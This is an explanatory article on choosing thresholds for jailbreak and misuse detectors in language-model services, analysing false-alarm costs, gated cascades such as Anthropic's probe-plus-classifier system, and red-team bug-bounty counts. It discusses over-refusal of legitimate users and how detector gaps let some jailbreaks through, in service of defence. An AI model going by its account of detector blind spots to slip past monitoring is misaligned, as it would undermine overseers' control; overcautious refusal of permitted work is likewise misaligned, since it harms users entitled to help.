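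If the cost of a miss is unknown, the operator can set a limit on false alarms and catch as many attacks as possible within it. This is the false-positive budget described earlier, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson criterion. The limit should depend on what the service does in response to an alarm.

### How the response changes the cost

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Benefit of a correct alarm |
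|---|---|---|
| Refuse the prompt | The user gets no answer | The model produces nothing harmful |
| Ask a second detector | Computation and a short delay | The second detector can still stop the attack |
| Send it to a human reviewer | Staff time, the user's privacy and perhaps a long wait | Prevents harm only if the service holds the reply |
| Stop the reply midway | The user loses the rest of an answer | Prevents only the part not yet shown |
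| Suspend the account | The user loses the whole service | Stops further attempts from that account |

A second check can make a much looser threshold worthwhile. If checking a benign prompt again is a hundredth as bad as wrongly refusing it, the chatbot's slope falls from 100 to 1. At its best threshold, the first detector then flags 15% of benign prompts instead of 0.055%, and catches 80% of attacks instead of 15%. This calculation leaves out the second detector's mistakes, but the two-stage system of Cunningham and colleagues uses the same principle. Its first stage can raise more false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything.

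Human review is much more expensive. At a TPR of 0.40 and an FPR of 0.01, a million prompts a day, 0.1% of them attacks, produce 10,390 alarms. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes 346 hours, or about 43 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. The reviewers would read 25 harmless prompts for every attack, which makes it easy to stop paying attention. If the user gets the answer while the case waits in a queue, the review can only help with later decisions, such as whether to suspend the account.

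Stopping a reply midway prevents little harm if the alarm comes late. A false alarm midway can also annoy the user more than a refusal at the start, because the user has waited for the answer and begun to read it.

### Counting by conversation and by user

The FPR per prompt understates how many people a detector affects, because each person may send many prompts. Conversations in WildChat have 2.52 turns on average, so an FPR of 1% per prompt would affect up to 2.5% of harmless conversations, or fewer if several false alarms fall in the same one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.6% in a ten-turn conversation and 63% over a month for someone who sends 100 prompts.

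Suspending an account after a single alarm would therefore be unreasonable at this FPR. Waiting for several alarms helps because attackers often send many attacks. Zhao and colleagues traced 3,903 uses of one jailbreak prompt to 211 users, an average of about 18 each. Suppose the service acts after five alarms in a month and the detector's errors are independent. At an FPR of 1%, it would wrongly act against 0.34% of people who send 100 harmless prompts. At a TPR of 40%, it would catch 95% of people who send 20 attacks.

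But errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that 5% of users work on a sensitive subject and have an FPR of 10%, while everyone else has an FPR of about 0.5%. The overall FPR is still 1%, but the five-alarm rule would now act against 4.9% of harmless users, nearly all of whom work on the sensitive subject. An evaluator therefore has to measure false alarms per account on real histories, because the rate per prompt doesn't determine them.

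### Detected attacks and prevented harm

The harm from a missed attack also depends on how the model responds to it, since some attacks would fail even without a filter. In tests by Xin and colleagues, Llama Guard flagged 88% of the prompts from an attack called DeepInception against the model Qwen2.5-7B, but none of those attacks would have succeeded without the filter. It flagged 87% of the prompts from another attack, TAP, against Mistral-7B, where 98% succeeded without a filter. Llama Guard therefore prevented no harmful answers in the first case and at least 85 per 100 attempts in the second, despite nearly identical detection rates.

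Even a successful jailbreak may produce a poor answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, using each of two attack methods to disguise the questions and answers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other. They expect attackers to find methods that do less damage to the answers.

Automatic judges can also overstate the harm. Tehabsim and colleagues audited 40 model outputs that the judge of HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, had marked as harmful. Only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm (7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 20%). The audit is small. The study's models are also small and old, so a more capable model may well give usable instructions more often.

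An operator can include these steps in the cost of a miss:

C_FN = P(the model complies) × P(the answer is usable) × cost of the resulting harm

If the model complies with 30% of missed attacks and 7.5% of those answers are usable, about one missed attack in 44 leads to actionable harm. A threshold chosen as if every miss were harmful would produce far too many false alarms. Both probabilities should be measured on attacks that the detector misses, since these may differ from the ones it catches.

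The test data can also reflect how much harm each error does. A reader of *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* proposed measuring recall on very harmful questions that the model answers, at a very low FPR on real traffic. This leaves out attacks the model would have refused. Attackers also adapt to defences, so a TPR measured on published attacks is not a forecast of the TPR after launch.

### What to compare a detector with

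The first alternative to consider is using no detector, which for the chatbot above costs less than running the detector at an FPR of 1%. The comparison should include computing costs and added delay. It should also use the model as deployed, with its own refusals, because a detector adds less to a model that already refuses most attacks.

Most services already have some safeguard, so they need to know which additional attacks a new detector would catch and how many false alarms it would add. Average detection rates don't show which attacks each detector catches. In the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues on Llama-2, for example, MTK had a much higher average than windowed perplexity but missed most of the SAA attacks, which windowed perplexity caught. Two detectors that each flag 1% of benign prompts may flag up to 2% together, so a fair test tightens their thresholds until the combination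 flags no more benign prompts than the existing safeguard did.

A new detector should also beat a simple baseline at the same FPR. Xin and colleagues show why the FPR has to match. PromptGuard caught nearly all the attack prompts in most of their tests, but it also flagged all their harmless prompts on related topics. At the same FPR of 6% on requests without jailbreaks, Llama Guard caught 96% of the harmful requests and InjecGuard caught 47%.

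Windowed perplexity is one suitable baseline. Another is a general language model with a one-line instruction to classify the prompt as harmful or benign. In CeSIA's tests from early 2025, general models with this instruction scored better than specialised products such as LLM Guard and Prompt Guard. Those two detected none of the plain harmful requests in some of the most dangerous categories.

The comparison used a weighted score and did not compare the models at the same false positive rate (FPR). One commenter suspected that the benign prompts were too easy to show how often general models flag harmless requests. Another reported a similar advantage over specialised guard models in separate work that did adjust for the FPR.

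A general model may still be too expensive to run on every prompt, because using a model to monitor itself roughly doubles the cost of the service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that its best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro with a classification prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A more complicated detector can therefore be worth deploying even if it catches no more attacks than the baseline, provided it saves enough money.

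### Is 1% the right budget?

Researchers often use an FPR of 1% as a realistic limit for deployment. A shared limit makes studies easier to compare, but operators have no special reason to adopt it. It may be needlessly strict for a service that escalates alarms to a second check that takes little compute, and far too loose for one that refuses prompts outright. Cunningham and colleagues considered even a 0.38% refusal rate in Anthropic's earlier system an obstacle to deployment.

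With human review, the number of reviewers sets the limit. If a team can handle K alarms a day, the threshold has to satisfy

TPR × attacks + FPR × benign prompts ≤ K

Suppose ten reviewers can each handle 200 alarms a day. If the detector sees a million prompts a day and 0.1% of them are attacks, the invented detector raises 2,000 alarms at an FPR of about 0.18%, where it catches 23% of attacks. An FPR of 1% would produce five times as many alarms as the team can read. If traffic doubles and the team doesn't grow, the FPR has to fall to roughly half. Provost and Fawcett note that such a shift in volume can also change which classifier is best.

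Some users can face far more mistaken refusals than the average FPR suggests. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports an FPR of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a much harder science test. Working chemists would be refused far more often than students asking basic questions. Larger classifiers had lower FPRs at the same level of protection, so part of the problem seems to be that small classifiers can't interpret difficult chemistry well enough.

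Xin and colleagues found that false alarms were most common on prompts about physical harm, followed by privacy and sexual content. Their examples include requests about the history of bomb technology and the Holocaust. Historians, doctors and teachers can have good reasons to ask about such subjects, and a refusal may harm them more than it harms someone who is only curious.

Languages raise a similar problem. More than 99% of ToxicChat is in English, but only 53% of the turns in WildChat are. A threshold set on ToxicChat could wrongly flag 0.2% of benign English prompts and 1.9% of benign prompts in other languages, and the overall FPR on traffic like WildChat's would still be 1%. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend auditing false positives across languages and subjects. About 3.4% of WildChat's turns are in French, so an evaluator would need about 29,000 random turns to get 1,000 French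 ones, which would contain only about ten false alarms at an FPR of 1%. Sampling each language separately is more efficient, because it gives the same information with much less labelling.

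## Setting thresholds when one detector passes cases to another

A service that doesn't have enough compute to run its best detector on every prompt can put one that needs less compute in front of it. This first detector, or gate, scores every prompt and forwards those whose scores reach its threshold. The service runs the second detector only on the forwarded prompts and refuses the ones it flags.

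A gate needs a lower threshold than a detector that refuses prompts itself. Forwarding a harmless prompt adds one run of the second detector, and the user usually still gets an answer, but the second detector can't catch an attack that the gate doesn't forward. If the gate forwards 90% of attacks, the system's TPR is at most 90%, however good the second detector is.

### The error rates and cost of two stages

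Suppose the system refuses a prompt only if the gate forwards it and the second detector flags it. Then

TPR = TPR₁ × (TPR of the second detector on the attacks it receives)

FPR = FPR₁ × (FPR of the second detector on the benign prompts it receives)

cost per prompt = c₁ + [π · TPR₁ + (1 − π) · FPR₁] · c₂

Here TPR₁ and FPR₁ are the gate's rates, c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each detector once, and π is the prevalence. The term in square brackets is the share of traffic that the gate forwards. When attacks are rare, it nearly equals the gate's FPR.

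The second detector's rates on forwarded prompts can differ from its rates on all traffic, because the two detectors may tend to flag the same prompts. For example, suppose the first detector is the invented one from the previous section, with an AUROC of 0.90. When set to forward 95% of attacks, it also forwards 48% of benign prompts. Suppose also that the second detector has a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 1% on all traffic, and that the service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks.

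| Arrangement | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Second detector on every prompt | 850 | 9,990 |
| With the gate, flags independent | 808 | 4,795 |
| With the gate, flags overlap as much as possible | 850 | 9,990 |
| With the gate, flags overlap as little as possible | 800 | 0 |

A gated system benefits when the two detectors' decisions are positively correlated on attacks, because the attacks that the gate does not forward are then mostly ones the second detector would have missed. Positive correlation on benign prompts is harmful, since the gate then tends to forward the prompts that the second detector wrongly flags. Two detectors that both react to technical vocabulary would probably be correlated on both attacks and benign prompts. An evaluator has to run both detectors on the same prompts to measure these correlations, because the detectors' separate error rates are compatible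 with every row of the table.

In the expected-cost rule, a miss by the gate counts only if the second detector would have caught the attack. The penalty for a false alarm by the gate includes the risk that the second detector wrongly refuses the prompt.

AUROC is a poor guide to how much a gate will save. Raising the invented gate's TPR from 95% to 99% raises the share of benign prompts it forwards from 48% to 78%, so most of the saving disappears. Wu and Wei trained probes of Anthropic's design on 20 language models and measured how far each probe's AUROC fell short of 1. In one test, that gap shrank by about 14% with each doubling of the model's size. This trend helps predict how well a probe on a new model will rank texts, but not how much traffic the probe would have to forward to catch 99% of attacks.

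### CPD Online in front of Llama Guard

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested CPD Online as a gate for Llama Guard on their stream of 17,297 prompts, 724 of them attacks. CPD Online adds almost no computation, while the first version of Llama Guard took 0.55 seconds per prompt on an H100 GPU, or 2.6 hours for the whole stream. They tried many gate thresholds and calculated the F1 of the combination at each.

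The threshold with the highest F1, which rounds to 0.82, saved 22.3% of the guard calls. Another threshold with the same rounded F1 saved 42.2%, or 7,301 calls. Alshaalan and Rodrigues consider the 42.2% figure more meaningful in practice.

F1 can be nearly the same despite such different savings because it ignores true negatives. Skipping a guard call changes F1 only if the guard would have flagged that prompt. The approximate counts can be calculated from the published precision and recall. The number of attacks caught is the recall times 724, and the number of false alarms is that number times (1/precision − 1).

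| | Precision | Recall | Attacks caught | False alarms | Guard calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard alone | 0.77 | 0.85 | 615 | 184 | 17,297 |
| With CPD Online as gate | 0.81 | 0.82 | 594 | 139 | 9,996 |

The 0.03 drop in recall means that the gate misses about 22 more of the 724 attacks, but it saves about 1.1 GPU-hours and avoids about 45 false alarms. Only about 67 of the 7,301 skipped calls affect F1, because the guard would have let the prompt through in all the others.

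These counts are uncertain because the published figures have only two decimals. The additional missed attacks could number from 15 to 28, and the false alarms avoided from 34 to 55. The counts would also vary randomly by a similar amount from one stream of this kind to another.

With the gate, the operator avoids two false alarms and saves three minutes of GPU time for each additional missed attack. The gate is a poor choice for the chatbot in the previous section, where a miss was as bad as ten wrong refusals. The 22 misses would count as 220 wrong refusals and the gate would prevent only 45, so the 1.1 GPU-hours saved would have to be worth the other 175. A service with little money for computing might still use the gate if the alternative were to run no guard at all.

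The gate's threshold is loose enough to forward 56% to 57% of the benign prompts. This range follows from the 7,301 skipped prompts, which include at least the 22 additional missed attacks and at most all 130 attacks that the combination missed. That FPR would be too high for a detector that refuses prompts itself, but here the guard clears nearly all the benign prompts it receives.

The two detectors' false alarms are positively correlated. If they were independent, the gate would have left about 104 of the guard's 184 false alarms, but it left about 139. Multiplying the two separate FPRs would therefore have underestimated the combined FPR.

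With the second version of Llama Guard, the gate avoided 33.8% of the calls, which saved 0.8 GPU-hours. Recall fell from 0.67 to 0.65 and precision stayed at 0.81. This means about 14 more missed attacks and 0 to 12 fewer false alarms, so nearly all of the benefit is reduced computation.

### How the gate's threshold was chosen

Alshaalan and Rodrigues used separate folds to choose thresholds on their main benchmark, but they describe no such split for this stream. They appear to have chosen the gate's threshold on the same prompts they used to measure its results. The bias is probably small because they chose only one threshold, but their rule increases it by picking the threshold that saves the most calls among those tied for the best rounded F1. The rounded figures give an F1 of about 0.815, which barely rounds to 0.82. On new prompts, the F1 could easily round to 0.81, the same as for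 the guard alone.

The researchers applied the same rule to windowed perplexity, which saved 18.2% of the calls to the first version of Llama Guard. Recall was 0.83 with this combination and 0.82 with CPD Online, so part of CPD Online's larger saving comes from dropping more attacks. The stream also favours CPD Online, because the researchers drew its benign prompts from a distribution with about three times the perplexity of the attacks, the condition in which windowed perplexity did worst in their other tests.

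A more suitable rule would limit the loss directly. For example, the operator could allow the gate to drop up to 1% of the attacks that the guard catches, find the threshold that saves the most calls within that limit, and check it on other prompts. With 615 such attacks, 1% is about six, and a count of six has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 13. Confirming a loss that small takes thousands of attacks, preferably of several kinds.

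### A gate with two thresholds

A gate can also refuse the most suspicious prompts without running the second detector. Google DeepMind tested this arrangement in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A probe allows prompts that score up to a lower threshold, refuses those that score at or above an upper one, and sends the rest to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The lower threshold should let very few attacks through. The upper one needs a strict limit on false positives, because the second detector cannot reverse a refusal. If 0.05% of benign prompts reach the upper threshold, another 8% fall between the two thresholds, and the second detector flags 1% of those, the system's FPR is 0.05% + (8% × 1%) = 0.13%.

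The researchers minimised a weighted error on validation data, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. When the probe sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error on the test data than either alone. Sending more than the best share made the results worse, because the probe was more reliable than Flash at extreme scores. However, the error bars are wide and overlap for most operating points.

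They also report that a combination could beat Flash alone at about 2% of its cost. This must be a different setting from the one that forwards 8% of prompts, because by the cost formula, forwarding 8% of prompts of average length costs at least 8% as much as running Flash on everything. The researchers produced the curve of cost against error by varying the thresholds and plotting the test results. They don't consider this a problem because they varied only one parameter.

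### Anthropic's cascade

Constitutional Classifiers++, the system of Cunningham and colleagues, uses a gate in a commercial service. A probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. If its score exceeds a threshold, a classifier that Anthropic built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too. The final score combines both:

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

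The probe's score thus still affects the decision after the probe forwards an exchange. If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the combined logit is −0.7, or a 33% probability of harm.

Combining the scores works best when the two detectors make different mistakes. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other, and averaging the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. But low correlation is a disadvantage when the probe acts as the gate, because an attack that only the classifier would detect may never reach it. To benefit from the combination, the system needs a gate threshold low enough to pass such attacks to the classifier.

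Anthropic ran the cascade on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, scoring the traffic without acting on the scores. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of what it received. The cascade would have refused 0.05% of all traffic.

The compute formula reproduces the savings that Cunningham and colleagues report. In an earlier cascade, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second and forwarded about 10% of the traffic. That cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The new cascade starts with a probe that uses almost no compute and forwards 5.5% of the traffic, so its total is about 0.055, or about an eighth of the earlier cascade's.

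### Refusal rates on WildChat and in production

The cascade accounts for little of the drop in refusal rate from 0.38% in Anthropic's 2025 system to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the 2025 design, which has no gate or probe, and that version refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The rebuild alone therefore achieved more than 90% of the reduction.

| System | Refusal rate set on WildChat | Refusal rate in production | Computing cost |
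|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 0.1% | 0.073% | 100% |
| Single exchange classifier | 0.1% | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade of two language models | 0.1% for the second stage alone | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Cascade with a probe | Not stated | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The first three systems refused 27% to 64% less production traffic than expected from the WildChat rate. Part of the gap for the cascade of two language models arises because the first stage does not pass on some exchanges that the second would have refused. The other two gaps must come from differences between WildChat and Anthropic's traffic. If Anthropic was willing to refuse 0.1% of its traffic, it could have lowered these thresholds and caught more attacks.

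The cascade with a probe uses by far the least compute, but it doesn't have the lowest refusal rate. The production figures come from different periods and models, so the difference between 0.036% and 0.050% may not be due to the detectors. All four figures include any attacks that the systems refused, so the share of traffic wrongly refused may be much lower.

### What the red-team counts support

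Cunningham and colleagues measured robustness as the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand queries. They offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could break the systems. Participants looked for a single method that would make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to at least six of the eight with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

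This rate measures how much searching it takes to find a weakness. It is not a miss rate, because people may submit thousands of queries while developing one method, and a method that works can then be used for many harmful requests.

The counts are small. The intervals below assume that discoveries occur independently and at a constant rate for each system.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
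|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two language models | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The cascade with a probe has the lowest rate, but the data are too limited to support Cunningham and colleagues' claim that it is the most robust of the four. If this cascade and the rebuilt 2025 design were equally hard to break, there would still be about a 15% chance that the cascade had at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities. The corresponding chance is 25% for the exchange classifier and 11% for the cascade of two language models.

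The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the rebuilt 2025 design. A difference at least this large in their favour would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. This is some evidence that the newer systems are harder to break as a group, but the counts give almost no indication of which of the three is best.

Nobody found a method that made the cascade with a probe answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Four methods did this against the rebuilt 2025 design. However, the cascade was tested with far fewer queries, so even if it were no more robust than the 2025 design, there would be about a 37% chance of finding no such method.

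The campaigns also differed in ways that affect the rate. For both cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, stopped counting their queries against a credit allowance, and shifted the rewards towards methods that answer more questions. No longer counting queries could lower the rate by encouraging people to submit more, while the sample questions could raise it by making it easier to succeed.

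Even the number of queries depends partly on the detector. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. A stricter detector pushes more people over that limit, which adds queries to the count and lowers the rate.

The counts also leave out some successful attacks. Experts working outside the reward programme found methods that worked across the questions against the cascade of two language models, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A fairer comparison would give the same people the same questions and equal time with each system, in random order. It would also need many more discoveries, because at the observed rates even a million queries would produce only about five for the cascade with a probe.

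### What other developers disclose

Anthropic has published the share of traffic that its gate forwards and the share that the cascade refuses. Google DeepMind gives the weights behind its thresholds and says that its findings informed the probes it deployed in Gemini, but its paper has no forwarding or refusal rate for live traffic. The 8% that its probe forwarded is a test result. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that its techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

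OpenAI has described the structure of its safeguards but published fewer of the numbers. Its GPT-5 system card, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, describes a fast first classifier that detects whether content is about biology. Because this classifier detects a topic rather than signs of a jailbreak, it forwards harmless biology questions by design, and the second stage must clear them.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, says the company added classifiers that read activations to detect misuse for hacking. The company also trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. The expected-cost rule supports treating these accounts differently. If 5% of their prompts are attacks instead of 0.1%, and a miss is as bad as ten wrong refusals, the required slope of the ROC curve falls from about 100 to about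 2.

OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that the safeguards will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. When the monitor for unauthorised actions by the model pauses a task, people using ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex may be able to review the action and continue. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. A false alarm therefore disrupts the second group more, which would justify a higher threshold for pausing their tasks, but OpenAI does not say whether it uses one.

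OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that this monitoring covers all use of Astra with tools, "with significant compute cost". Neither document gives a threshold, a forwarding rate or a refusal rate for harmless traffic. *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking-related jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The model itself made these refusals, and without its and its predecessor's refusal rates on harmless requests, we can't tell how much of the increase comes from refusing more requests of every kind.

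### Would a faster guard make gates unnecessary?

The case for a gate depends on how long the second detector takes to run. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, argue that services ration their checks only because guard models run slowly on ordinary GPUs. They propose a chip that would run a guard model in about a millisecond, so a service could check every prompt and every part of a reply. They are designing the chip themselves and have not yet built it, so its speed is an estimate.

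On a current NVIDIA B300 GPU, they measured 26.8 milliseconds to generate a typical verdict with a model of 1.7 billion parameters, not counting the time to read the prompt. At that speed, the 7,301 calls that CPD Online saved would have taken about three minutes of GPU time instead of 1.1 hours. If the gate still missed 22 more attacks, few operators would have reason to keep it just to save computation.

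Removing a gate can also increase false alarms. Llama Guard raised about 45 more when it examined the whole stream. The guard models that Manohararajah and Thangarasa trained for their chip flagged 9.8% and 20.0% of the prompts in PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Such prompts are much harder than ordinary traffic, but a guard that examines everything has to keep false positives within the limit by itself. An operator who removes a gate therefore has to reset the guard's threshold on all traffic and compare performance with and without the gate at the same FPR.
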